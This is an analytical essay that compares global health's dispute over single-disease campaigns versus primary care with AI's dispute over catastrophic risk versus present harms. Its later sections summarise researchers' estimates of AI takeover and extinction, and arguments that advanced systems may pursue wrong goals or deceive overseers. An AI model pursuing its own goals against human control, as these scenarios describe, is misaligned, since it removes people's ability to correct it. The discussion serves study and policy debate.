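# Catastrophic AI risk and present AI harms: what the dispute between disease campaigns and primary care shows

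## The two disputes

Since at least the 1960s, global health planners and donors have disagreed over whether to fund campaigns against single diseases or general services that treat whoever walks in. AI researchers and policy advisers have a similar long-running dispute over whether to concentrate on catastrophes that more powerful systems might cause or on harms that systems already cause. Both disputes are partly about which problem is bigger and partly about whether work on one takes away from work on the other. Health planners have had six decades to see what happens when the two approaches grow side by side, so their experience is worth comparing with the newer dispute over AI.

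### Vertical, horizontal and diagonal

A vertical programme fights one disease with its own budget, staff, targets and reporting line. In a polio vaccination round, for example, vaccinators go from house to house for a few days and give oral vaccine drops to every child under five. The vaccinators, cool boxes and street maps belong to the polio programme during the round, and its managers report the number of children reached to a national polio office and its foreign donors. A mother who asks a vaccinator about her own cough will probably get directions to a clinic. Anne Mills (2005), in *Mass campaigns versus general health services*, traces the word "vertical" to this chain of command, in which a specialised service directs, supervises and carries out the work with its own staff.

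The horizontal approach means funding the general health services that treat all conditions, especially primary care, where patients go first. In a district clinic, for example, the same nurse may see a feverish child, a pregnant woman and a man with high blood pressure in one morning. Her salary comes from the general health budget, and an inspector could not judge the quality of the clinic by counting cases of any single disease.

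The diagonal approach uses the money and targets of a disease programme to strengthen the general services it depends on. Suppose a donor gives a grant for HIV treatment. Patients on treatment need regular blood tests, so the grant pays for a laboratory in the district hospital, where technicians also test for tuberculosis and anaemia. The donor still gets its HIV figures, and the hospital's other patients can use the laboratory. In *The local bases of global public health*, the historian of medicine Bhattacharya (2008) made a similar argument, urging policymakers to interlink vertical and horizontal programmes and noting that some national programmes had already integrated the two to varying degrees.

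### The health dispute since 1965

In 1965 the World Health Organization (WHO) published *Mass campaigns and general health services*, by C. L. Gonzalez, which set out the dispute in terms that people still use. Gonzalez described two "apparently conflicting approaches". One builds permanent institutions to deal with a wide range of health problems over the long term. The other attacks a given problem with "single-purpose machinery". He thought that countries eventually need the permanent institutions, but that specific measures against certain diseases can improve health much sooner.

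He wanted countries to combine campaigns and general services rather than choose one permanently, with a single scheme of general services as the eventual goal. He thought that whether a campaign suited a particular disease depended on the disease's importance, its economic burden, what the population wanted, and whether the tools and administration were adequate. The concern behind this view predated his paper. In 1951 WHO's Director-General reported a growing awareness that many eradication campaigns would have only temporary effects unless permanent health services followed them.

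Malaria control is an example of how the combination was supposed to work. As Mills describes it, dedicated workers sprayed houses with insecticide and made regular rounds to ask about fevers. They gave each suspected case a first treatment and took a blood slide, and if the laboratory found malaria, a worker returned with the full course. Once cases had fallen, general health workers in villages and health centres were to take over the search for new ones. Nepal began this handover in six districts in 1974 but did not apply it on a large scale until 1988.

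In 1978, governments meeting at Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan, declared a commitment to primary health care for all. The retrospective in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Primary Health Care for All* (2018) describes it as the first worldwide commitment of its kind, and records that the money for it never came. Global health agencies soon turned instead to vertical schemes of proven cost-effectiveness, such as immunisation. Julia Walsh and Kenneth Warren provided the rationale in 1979 with "selective primary health care", a short list of cheap measures against the deadliest diseases. The large HIV funds came after 2000. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria opened in 2002, and the United States launched its own HIV programme, PEPFAR, in 2003.

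In 2005 Mills concluded that the previous forty years had taught rather little. Many low-income countries were no closer to the strong network of general services that Gonzalez had wanted, and she thought he would have been dismayed by the number of disease initiatives competing for the same scarce health workers. The one clear change in the argument was a proposed middle way, in which general services would concentrate on a limited package of cost-effective treatments. Supporters of vertical programmes said this approach lacked evidence of success, and supporters of the horizontal approach found it technocratic.

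Her complaint about the evidence matters most for any comparison. A 2001 review for the Commission on Macroeconomics and Health had found many opinion pieces but very few empirical studies of the two approaches, and most of those studies were of poor quality and came from a handful of countries. Three years after Mills, Bhattacharya still called the debate largely "accusatory", with each side blaming the other for weakening its plans and both arguing from theoretical models. The early literature therefore shows what people believed more reliably than it shows what programmes did.

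The dispute has resumed, partly because of AI. *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions*, a Center for Global Development blog post written after the shutdown of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, estimates that the AI boom could produce $37 billion to $100 billion a year in new giving. It proposes that $2.55 billion of that go each year to the health systems of committed governments instead of to more or bigger vertical programmes. The author discloses having managed an initiative of this kind for many years.

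### The two AI agendas

The catastrophic-risk agenda aims to prevent AI from causing mass death, loss of human control or extinction. The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, says its central questions are what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control, and how to prevent a takeover by a system whose goals conflict with human values. The present-harms agenda addresses harms AI already causes. An essay in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers.

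Journalists and researchers usually call work on catastrophic risk "AI safety" and work on present harms "AI ethics". *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that both names mislead a little. A person arrested because of a faulty face match has a safety problem, and protecting future generations is an ethical aim. Many people work on both agendas or on neither.

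The other common pair of labels, "near-term" and "long-term", does more damage. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that it runs together four separate matters:

- capabilities, or whether the harm comes from current systems or from much more advanced ones;
- impacts, or whether the effects on society are immediate or lie much further in the future;
- certainty, or how well people understand the harm and how speculative it is;
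- extremity, or whether to look at harms of every size or to put the very large ones first.

Each of the four is a matter of degree, and a harm can be at the "near" end of one and the "far" end of another. Software that turns down qualified job applicants because of their race is a current system with an immediate and fairly well-understood effect. If employers everywhere used such software for thirty years, it might entrench an inequality that would be hard to undo, which is a distant and possibly extreme effect of present technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting this kind of question because it belonged to neither camp.

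The labels also lead people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such systems arriving soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides really disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem now. The labels hide moral differences as well. Someone who thinks the worst-off come first may choose to work on fairness whatever the forecasts are.

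"Long-term" has since become harder to defend even as a statement about dates. In 2024, Häggström proposed dropping the term because estimates of when AI might rival humans had shrunk from decades to, often, single-digit years. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, assuming business as usual. The survey defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on an equivalent scale. A purely financial disaster could qualify, so these are not estimates of extinction, but they cover a five-year period, which is not the long term in any ordinary sense.

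In the health dispute, Gonzalez considered the single-purpose campaign the quick measure and general services the long-term one. In AI, by contrast, people call the agenda with the narrower target "long-term". If the two disputes resemble each other, they do so in how people organise and pay for the work, not in when the harm arrives.

### The public clash of 2023

The split among AI researchers was several years old when it became widely known. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might replace humans. They also asked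 for measures the other camp wanted, including independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to separate real from synthetic media.

The research they cited included a 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models. Its listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* describes a more mixed response than its headline suggests. The four agreed with several of the recommendations, and noted that they had made some of them first, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the site of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing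 exploitative labour practices. So the two groups agreed on some policies, and much of the anger was about which dangers the public would hear about.

The second statement was a single sentence, published on 30 May. It read in part that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). More than 350 people signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Because heads of AI companies had signed, some critics suspected an industry ploy. Volunteers who had collected the signatures answered in TIME that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. The complaint they had heard most often was that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

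That complaint, the distraction claim, is that attention to catastrophic AI risk reduces attention to, or action on, present harms. Häggström set out to write about two camps accusing each other equally, but found that calls for the other side to get less attention came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He says his own sympathies lie more with AI safety, but his account fits the record. Hinton, for example, called the prospect of AI replacing humans a more serious threat than bias, and in the same sentence said that people need to confront bias urgently.

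Not everyone took a side. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, cited a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study whose members wanted urgent attention for both present harms and uncertain future hazards. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute itself joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in a letter that addressed both. The tension has continued despite these efforts. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sort responses to it into four kinds: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and "critical bridging", in which the camps work on shared problems.

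### What the two agendas can compete for

Writers on AI have borrowed comparisons from neighbouring fields. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) takes its model from climate policy, which is divided between cutting emissions and adapting to the warming that happens anyway. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why an effective altruist would buy malaria nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". She was presenting health and AI as rivals for one donor's money, not comparing the disputes within each field. No published work seems to have compared the vertical–horizontal dispute in health with the AI one, so this report draws the comparison from the two literatures.

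In that comparison, the catastrophic-risk agenda roughly corresponds to the vertical programme, with a small set of named targets and its own specialist staff and funders. The present-harms agenda is closer to general services, since much of it relies on courts, labour inspectors and privacy regulators who deal with whatever complaints arrive. The match is loose, but it lets us ask a more exact question than whether one agenda distracts from the other, because they could compete for at least four things.

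The most obvious competition is over money. Bristow and colleagues record a belief among AI ethics researchers that funding for existential risk comes at their expense, and note that some on the other side dispute the imbalance. There is also competition over people and institutions. Mills describes disease initiatives competing for the same health workers, and similar complaints are made that AI safety groups recruit more students and place more allies in government.

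The third is attention. Ministers, newspapers and voters can follow only so many dangers at once, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) takes that limit as the starting point for its ranking of AI risks. The fourth is trust, and with it legitimacy, which means that the public and the people affected accept that those setting an agenda are entitled to set it. Bhattacharya saw the importance of legitimacy in the failed campaign to eradicate malaria, in which a handful of officials could not force overarching policies on very different societies. Jecker and colleagues similarly object that the philosophers and technology executives who speak for humanity's long-term future are too alike to represent all of humanity.

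For each of the four, growth in one agenda can help or harm the other. Häggström describes two fields that together make up a larger one. If the larger field's resources are fixed, whatever one part gains the other loses, and this loss is called displacement. If success in one part draws new resources into the larger field, some may also reach the other part. This is one form of spillover, which is an effect, good or bad, of a programme on outcomes it was not designed to change. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and the answer may differ among the four.

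A donor who cares only about polio may give money that no clinic would otherwise have received, so a clinic loses no funding, but its only nurse spends the week of the vaccination round away from her patients. Similarly, a philanthropist who cares only about extinction may leave the budget for studying biased software untouched but hire away the engineers who would have studied it. Those engineers might then help write an incident-reporting law that people harmed by today's systems can use.

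## The case for narrow programmes

Defenders of narrow programmes argue that poor countries cannot pay for everything at once, that a few problems cause most of the harm, and that some of those problems have cheap remedies. They can accept that a vaccination round has a drawback when it takes a clinic's only nurse away for a week. Their ultimate aim, as Bhattacharya describes it, is to eradicate a disease.

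### Ranking diseases by burden and remedy

The best-known statement of this view is Walsh and Warren's *Selective Primary Health Care* (1980), first published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1979, a year after the Alma-Ata conference. They called the conference's goal of care for all "above reproach", then considered its cost. The World Bank had estimated that basic services for all the poor in developing countries would cost $5.4 billion to $9.3 billion by 2000, in 1975 prices. That would provide one health worker for every 1,500 to 2,000 people and one clinic for every 8,000 to 12,000. The estimate covered only construction and initial training, not salaries, drugs, repairs, or the clean water and better food supply that the conference had also promised.

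Because money and staff were limited, Walsh and Warren proposed ranking diseases by how many people have them, how badly they disable people, how often they kill, and how feasible they are to control, including the cost. By these criteria, malaria ranked above Lassa fever and roundworm. Malaria killed a smaller share of its patients than Lassa fever and infected fewer people than roundworm, but it killed about a million children a year in Africa alone, and health workers could often control it with insecticide or preventive drugs. Lassa fever had killed 30% to 66% of patients in the few known outbreaks, but nobody knew how it spread and there was no vaccine. Roundworm infected a billion people, but it seldom killed or disabled them, and people without good sanitation soon caught it again.

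Walsh and Warren then ranked the major infections of the developing world in the same way. The top group was diarrhoeal diseases, measles, malaria, whooping cough, neonatal tetanus and schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Respiratory infections killed very many children, but Walsh and Warren put them in the middle group because nobody had a dependable remedy.

Walsh and Warren designed a programme small enough for a mobile team to deliver by vehicle, visiting each community every four to six months. The team would vaccinate children against measles, diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, vaccinate pregnant women against tetanus, and encourage mothers to breastfeed for longer. It would also leave malaria drugs for feverish children under three, and packets of oral rehydration salts to replace fluid lost through diarrhoea. Walsh and Warren expected that reaching only half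 the children and mothers would cut deaths from measles by at least half and deaths from malaria by a quarter.

Walsh and Warren estimated that this package would cost $0.25 per person a year, and $200 to $250 for each infant or child death averted. For basic primary care the median figures were $2 per person a year and $700 per death averted, while community water supplies and sanitation cost $3,600 to $4,300 per death averted. In the rural African district of 500,000 people they used as a model, the package would cost $125,000 a year and avert 500 to 625 deaths. At the birth and death rates they assumed, about 3,400 infants died in such a district every year, so most infant deaths would still occur. They called the package an interim strategy, to use until comprehensive care could reach everyone.

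In 1982 UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, adopted a version of the package known as GOBI, for growth monitoring, oral rehydration, breastfeeding and immunisation. Growth charts, on which health workers plot a child's weight, replaced the malaria drugs, which planners thought too expensive. Tollman, Doherty and Mulligan write in *General Primary Care* that selective measures were meant to be an entry point into the wider health system and proved especially useful in control and eradication campaigns.

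The argument has four premises:

1. Poor countries cannot soon afford good care for every illness.
2. A few diseases cause a large share of the deaths.
3. Some of these diseases have cheap remedies that work.
4. Money spent on those remedies first will save more lives than the same money spread over all services.

### Does the low price leave out shared costs?

The fourth premise depends on the cost per death averted, and critics object, with some justification, that this figure leaves out costs the package shares with other services. Walsh and Warren took their cost per patient from a study of health services in Botswana. On one 490-mile trip, a team saw 753 patients for $951.26, which covered transport, equipment, drugs and salaries. It did not cover the schools that had trained the staff, or a hospital for children who needed more than oral rehydration salts. The figures for basic care,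 by contrast, included capital costs as well as running costs.

Walsh and Warren also acknowledged that nobody had yet tried a package like theirs, so they were comparing a projection with the results of real projects. One of those, a medical care project in Narangwal, India, averted infant deaths for $144 each, less than the projected cost per death averted with the selective package. But its cost per death averted was much higher for children aged one to three. Walsh and Warren counted only deaths, so they left out benefits such as the hours women save carrying water when a supply is nearby.

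Still, the omitted costs would have to be about twice the counted ones before the package stopped being better value than the median basic-care project. A planner deciding what to add to an existing service is also right to look only at the extra cost, because the nursing school is there either way. But where there is no service to add to, somebody has to train the nurses first, and the package looks cheap because another budget pays for the training.

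### Smallpox

The campaign against smallpox is the best case for narrow programmes, because it eradicated the disease. It began with little support. Four earlier attempts to eradicate a disease, including one against malaria, failed. The Soviet Union proposed the smallpox campaign in 1958, but little happened for seven years. D. A. Henderson, the American epidemiologist who later led the campaign, recalls in Henderson and Klepac (2013), *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, that WHO's member states debated the plan for three days in 1966. It needed 58 votes and got 60. Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, repeats an anecdote that WHO's Director-General wanted an American in charge so that Americans would take the blame when the campaign failed.

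The plan called for $2.4 million a year from WHO's own budget. WHO's official history later put the total cost at about $300 million, around two thirds of it paid by the affected countries. It estimated the savings at more than $1 billion a year, because countries could stop vaccinating, treating and quarantining people. On those figures, the annual savings are more than three times the total cost of the campaign.

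Price also influenced the choice of disease. In the 1960s the United States planned to pay for measles vaccination in West Africa for a few years and then leave the countries to continue it. Henderson thought this was bad practice, because measles vaccine cost $1.75 a dose and the countries could not afford 10 cents. Smallpox vaccine cost one or two cents, so he and his colleagues proposed a programme against both diseases, so that the countries could keep up at least part of the work.

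Henderson considered the vaccine even more important than the strategy for using it. Vaccinators in the tropics needed a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive a month at 37°C, but in 1967 perhaps 80% or more of the vaccine intended for the campaign was seriously substandard. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands helped test it, and by 1973 all of it met the standard. A new forked needle used a quarter of the usual dose. A person could learn to use it in 15 minutes and then vaccinate 500 people a day.

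The smallpox campaign first aimed to vaccinate at least 80% of each country's population. According to the article *Smallpox*, this had worked in northern countries but failed where the disease was most common. In West and Central Africa, a year and a half into the campaign, the epidemiologist William Foege and his colleagues switched to surveillance and containment. Every health centre reported its smallpox cases each week, even if it had none. When a case appeared, a team of two or three people vaccinated everyone nearby and searched for more cases. In Indonesia, searchers showed schoolchildren a picture of the rash, and the children could often tell them which houses had smallpox. In *Confronting emerging infections*, Foege (1998) recalls that his region reached zero cases on time and under budget.

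The number of countries where smallpox was endemic fell from 31 in 1967 to five in 1973. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated.

The smallpox campaign had many features of a vertical programme. According to Henderson's obituary, *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication*, he sent supplies straight to a country when the WHO regional office was slow. But the campaign relied heavily on general health staff. The weekly reports came from ordinary health centres. In India they passed through so many offices that they arrived too late, so 130,000 health personnel periodically searched villages, and eventually every house, for ten days at a time. The first searches found tens or even hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India had its last case little more than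 18 months after the searches began.

Cohen reviewed 118 publications on the smallpox campaign and describes it as a hybrid, with separate management and targets but with basic health services providing surveillance and support. Many countries got better results by managing their existing resources well, without large budget increases. The $300 million therefore probably omits much of the cost of employing and training health service staff, so the shared-cost objection applies to smallpox too. But the campaign saved more than $1 billion a year, so it would have been a bargain at several times the price. General services also gained from it. Brazil's weekly smallpox reports grew into a national epidemiological bulletin, and the campaign led to WHO's wider immunisation programme of 1974.

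Henderson doubted that other programmes could repeat this success. In 1980, at a meeting about which disease to eradicate next, he and the virologist Frank Fenner said there was no suitable candidate. The organisers of later meetings did not invite them back. Decades later he made an exception only for guinea worm. Smallpox shows how much a narrow programme can achieve when the disease is easy to recognise and the vaccine is cheap and reliable, but it is weaker evidence about programmes without those advantages.

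### The argument for a separate catastrophic-risk agenda

People who want a separate agenda for catastrophic AI risk also start from scarcity, but they put more weight on the size of the loss. Their argument can be set out in five premises:

1. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would be permanent.
2. The chance of one is high enough to justify acting now.
3. Few people work on preventing it.
4. The work needs special skills.
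5. An agenda that covered every AI harm would neglect the worst one.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped to invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, defended the first two in a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die, and said that even if they did not, a takeover would end human self-determination.

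The loss from an AI takeover would be permanent because no court or legislature would have the power to put things right. Today, a court can free someone whom the police arrested because of a faulty face match, and a legislature can ban the software. Present harms, such as those from biased hiring software, can also last, but the people harmed could still fight them.

The estimates of this risk are high, but they measure different things. Christiano put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and he hoped governments would slow it down. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% in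 a September 2026 post, reported in Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026).

Hubinger was reacting to the prospect of systems that improve themselves until they far surpass people, not to the systems he works with now, which he considers low-risk. Writing as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he had called most current language models "pretty well aligned". Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning behind his worry in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. They argue that AI will not stop at human ability, and that systems beyond it will probably pursue goals, probably the wrong ones, with lethal results. They expect extinction if anyone builds such a system with current methods.

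The obvious objection to these numbers is that none of them is a measured frequency. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) replies that people who manage risk often have to work with rough expert judgements, and that the worse the possible loss, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. His example is the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers put it at about one in 100. Managers overruled the engineers who warned against launching in the cold, and seven people died. For AI, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in ten million, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. If Hubinger's estimate were 100 times too high, the remaining risk would still be about 10,000 times that limit. Price notes that there are major figures on both sides of the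 dispute, but his argument holds as long as the worried ones have a reasonable chance of being right.

The claim that few people work on the problem was stronger a few years ago. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on it. Since then governments have set up AI safety institutes, and in July 2026 more than 1,300 AI workers signed a letter asking the US government for measures to slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI. But the signatories don't necessarily work on the problem, and the field may still be too small despite its growth. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic, which has a department for alignment research, had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

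As for skills, much of the research concerns systems that their supervisors cannot fully check. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes one proposal, called debate, in which an AI system defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself. A person who could not judge the answer directly may still be able to judge which system won. Smallpox vaccinators, by contrast, needed 15 minutes of training. But some of the skills are also useful outside the catastrophic-risk agenda. Researchers who study the internal workings of models can look for hidden discrimination as well as for deception. The fourth premise is therefore a stronger argument for funding specialists than for keeping them in a separate field.

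The fifth premise, which calls for a separate agenda, is the most disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject it. They think AI safety should include all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and that people should judge each project on its merits. If catastrophic risk is as serious as Christiano says, work on it should do well in that comparison. Defenders of a separate agenda can reply that a general forum will favour harms that already have visible victims. Price gives an example that supports them. In 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI already poses risks. He thought its editors had dismissed the concerns of leading scientists without the expertise to do so. But he wanted one community to deal with both present harms and catastrophic risk, which suggests that catastrophic risk needs people with the authority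 to keep it on the agenda, whether or not they have their own field.

### Is there a remedy to rank?

Walsh and Warren's method raises a more basic problem for the catastrophic-risk agenda. They ranked malaria above Lassa fever because malaria had a remedy, even though Lassa fever could kill more than half its patients. Catastrophic AI risk looks more like Lassa fever. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes that AI systems themselves will find the answer.

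Suppose a research programme cost $1 billion and lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, it would avert eight million expected deaths at $125 each, which would make it among the most cost-effective programmes. But nobody has measured such a reduction, and if the true figure were a thousand times smaller, each expected death averted would cost $125,000. Price considers a related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that tiny probabilities of enormous losses could be used to justify almost anything. He answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be true, but the chance that any one project prevents the disaster could still be tiny.

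There are three replies to this. One comes from Walsh and Warren themselves, who recommended research into cheaper and better treatments for diseases that lacked a good remedy, such as leprosy and tuberculosis. Such research cost little for the number of people infected. In 1978 the world spent about $15 million on malaria research, or two cents for each infected person. On this view the catastrophic-risk agenda resembles a research programme rather than a vaccination campaign, and should be judged on whether its chance of success makes it worth funding. If Christiano is right about the next three years, it may have less time than a medical programme.

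Another reply, from Foege, is that the people who began the smallpox campaign did not know how to eradicate the disease and could not wait until they knew everything. This is encouraging, but they already had a vaccine that worked and had to learn how to use it, whereas alignment researchers are still looking for a method that works.

The third reply is that there is a remedy, which is to build the dangerous systems more slowly or not at all. Bensinger and colleagues argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Christiano wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because otherwise a rival could steal a powerful system and slowing down would no longer help. A system that is never built can do no harm, but it is unclear whether competing companies and governments would agree to wait, and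 what people would lose in the meantime. Much of the work of getting them to agree would fall to legislators, diplomats and regulators rather than to alignment specialists. Tuberculosis is a rough counterpart on Walsh and Warren's list. It killed many people and had a treatment that worked but took years to complete, and they put it in the middle group.

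## The case for general services and present harms

A mobile team that visits a village every four months cannot look after a tuberculosis patient whose treatment lasts for years. Defenders of general services think that much illness needs similarly long care, from health workers who live nearby, stay, and can deal with patients' other health problems. Halfdan Mahler, the Danish doctor who championed this view as WHO's Director-General from 1973 to 1988, had spent most of the 1950s working on tuberculosis in India. According to *Negotiating social medicine in a postcolonial context*, colleagues traced his commitment to primary health care to those years.

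### What the delegates at Alma-Ata wanted

About 3,000 delegates from 134 governments and 67 international organisations attended the Alma-Ata conference on primary health care (Cueto, 2004). The *Declaration of Alma-Ata* (International Conference on Primary Health Care, 1978), which they approved by acclamation, called health a fundamental human right and set a target for everyone to be healthy enough by 2000 to lead "a socially and economically productive life".

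The delegates meant to reach this goal through primary health care, which was to include at least health education, enough food, safe water and sanitation, care for mothers and children, immunisation, control of local endemic diseases, treatment of common illnesses and injuries, and essential drugs. They therefore accepted work on particular diseases, but wanted it to be part of a permanent local service that the country could afford. They also wanted those in charge of farming, housing and education to share the work. Local people would have a right and a duty to help plan their care.

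Much of the reasoning came from a 1975 report by WHO and UNICEF. It blamed most illness in poor countries on malnutrition and on respiratory, diarrhoeal and insect-borne diseases, and described these as results of "poverty, squalor and ignorance". If that is right, rehydration salts can save a child from one bout of diarrhoea, but the child will fall ill again because the family still drinks from the same well. Supporters of the Alma-Ata programme therefore called the salts a Band-Aid. Their point about causes does not settle how to spend a small budget, because salts cost far less than water pipes and can save children who would die before the pipes were laid.

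Patients also tend to have more than one illness. Roberts, in *Vertical and horizontal funding for health*, gives the example of someone who receives HIV drugs but cannot get treatment for the infections that HIV makes them vulnerable to. An HIV programme could count this patient as a success even though those infections go untreated.

The delegates were much vaguer about money and methods. WHO had no large fund for training village health workers or building health centres, and a 1986 study found that cost estimates varied so widely that they showed how little anyone knew about the cost. Argentina's military government endorsed the Declaration but made no tangible reform. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, when governments met again in Kazakhstan in 2018 to renew the commitment, WHO's Director-General said that about half the world's people still lacked essential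 health services.

### The campaign against malaria

Supporters of primary health care also argued that disease campaigns leave little behind when they end, and their main example was the Global Malaria Eradication Programme. Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, count its setbacks among the main things that prompted the primary health care movement.

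The campaign relied on the insecticide DDT. Many malaria mosquitoes rest on an indoor wall after they bite, and DDT sprayed on the wall kept killing them for six months or more, while the older insecticide had to be sprayed weekly. The malariologist George Macdonald used a mathematical model to show that shortening adult mosquitoes' lives would do far more against malaria than reducing their numbers. A mosquito that bites an infected person cannot pass malaria on until the parasite has matured inside it, which takes roughly ten days. If 90% of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35% live that long. If spraying lowers daily survival to 70%, only about 3% do. Draining half the marshes might only halve the number of infectious mosquitoes.

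Supporters of eradication were in a hurry, because mosquitoes resistant to DDT had appeared in Greece in 1951 and they wanted to finish before the insecticide stopped working. Critics replied that many countries had no public health system to support such a campaign. They also warned that people would lose their immunity to malaria and be in danger if protection lapsed. WHO's experts planned the work in four phases, which Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth (2014), in *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka*, describe:

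1. Preparation: the country set up a national malaria service.
2. Attack: teams sprayed every house in the malarious areas for about four years, until fewer than 0.5 people per 1,000 had malaria in a year.
3. Consolidation: the teams stopped spraying, and the malaria service searched for the remaining cases and treated them before the infection could spread.
4. Maintenance: after three years without a locally acquired case, the general health service took over and watched for malaria's return.

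The experts wanted the malaria services to be autonomous so that ordinary bureaucracy would not slow them down. International money went only to countries that adopted WHO's goal and methods, and managers abandoned older measures such as draining marshes. WHO trained new malariologists, preferably young ones, because it thought experienced ones would keep changing the plan to suit local conditions. According to Nájera and colleagues, many of the new services lost touch with general health services and could not adapt when conditions changed.

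The campaign succeeded in 25 countries. According to *The Global Health System*, most of these were relatively rich or were islands, and a few were poor countries with good health infrastructure and seasonal malaria. Elsewhere it often stalled in the consolidation phase. A spraying team needs trucks, insecticide and a timetable, but finding the last cases requires someone whom villagers will go to when they have a fever, or who will visit every house. Nájera and colleagues write that nobody had a clear idea how to organise this. By 1962 WHO had recognised the gap and started a programme, mainly for Africa, to build health services alongside preparations for spraying, but it had no model of the minimum a country needed. The United States, which had paid more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing in 1963. In 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted that some countries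 could only control malaria for the time being.

### Sri Lanka and India

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, had been a model for training malariologists. It skipped the preparation phase because it already had malaria fairly well under control, and its postal service could carry a blood slide to the central laboratory within a day. In 1963 it recorded 17 cases, 11 of them from abroad. That April it stopped spraying except around jungle areas, and new cases appeared within months. The authorities had become complacent and disbanded many spraying teams, according to *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka*. An epidemic in 1967 and 1968 caused more than 500,000 cases.

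Nájera and colleagues blame a surveillance system that failed to react to four years of clear deterioration, although malariologists had known for decades that epidemics came back periodically. Sri Lanka had laboratories and a law requiring prompt reporting of cases, but nobody acted on the rising numbers in time, which is a slightly different failure from the one Alma-Ata's supporters had in mind. Karunaweera and colleagues think the exact cause is unclear, since few records survive. They suggest that migrants, carriers without symptoms, changes in mosquito behaviour and resistance to drugs and insecticides may all have contributed.

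India had about 75 million malaria cases and 800,000 deaths in 1947. In 1961, three years into its eradication programme, it reported fewer than 50,000 cases and no deaths, but by 1976 cases had risen to 6.47 million. In *A historical perspective of malaria policy and control in India*, Sam, Karmakar and colleagues (2024) attribute the resurgence to insecticide resistance, migration, irregular supplies of DDT, and planners who left out the towns. They add that staff shortages and poor training made surveillance too weak to find the remaining cases. India later merged malaria control into primary health care, after another malaria plan missed its target.

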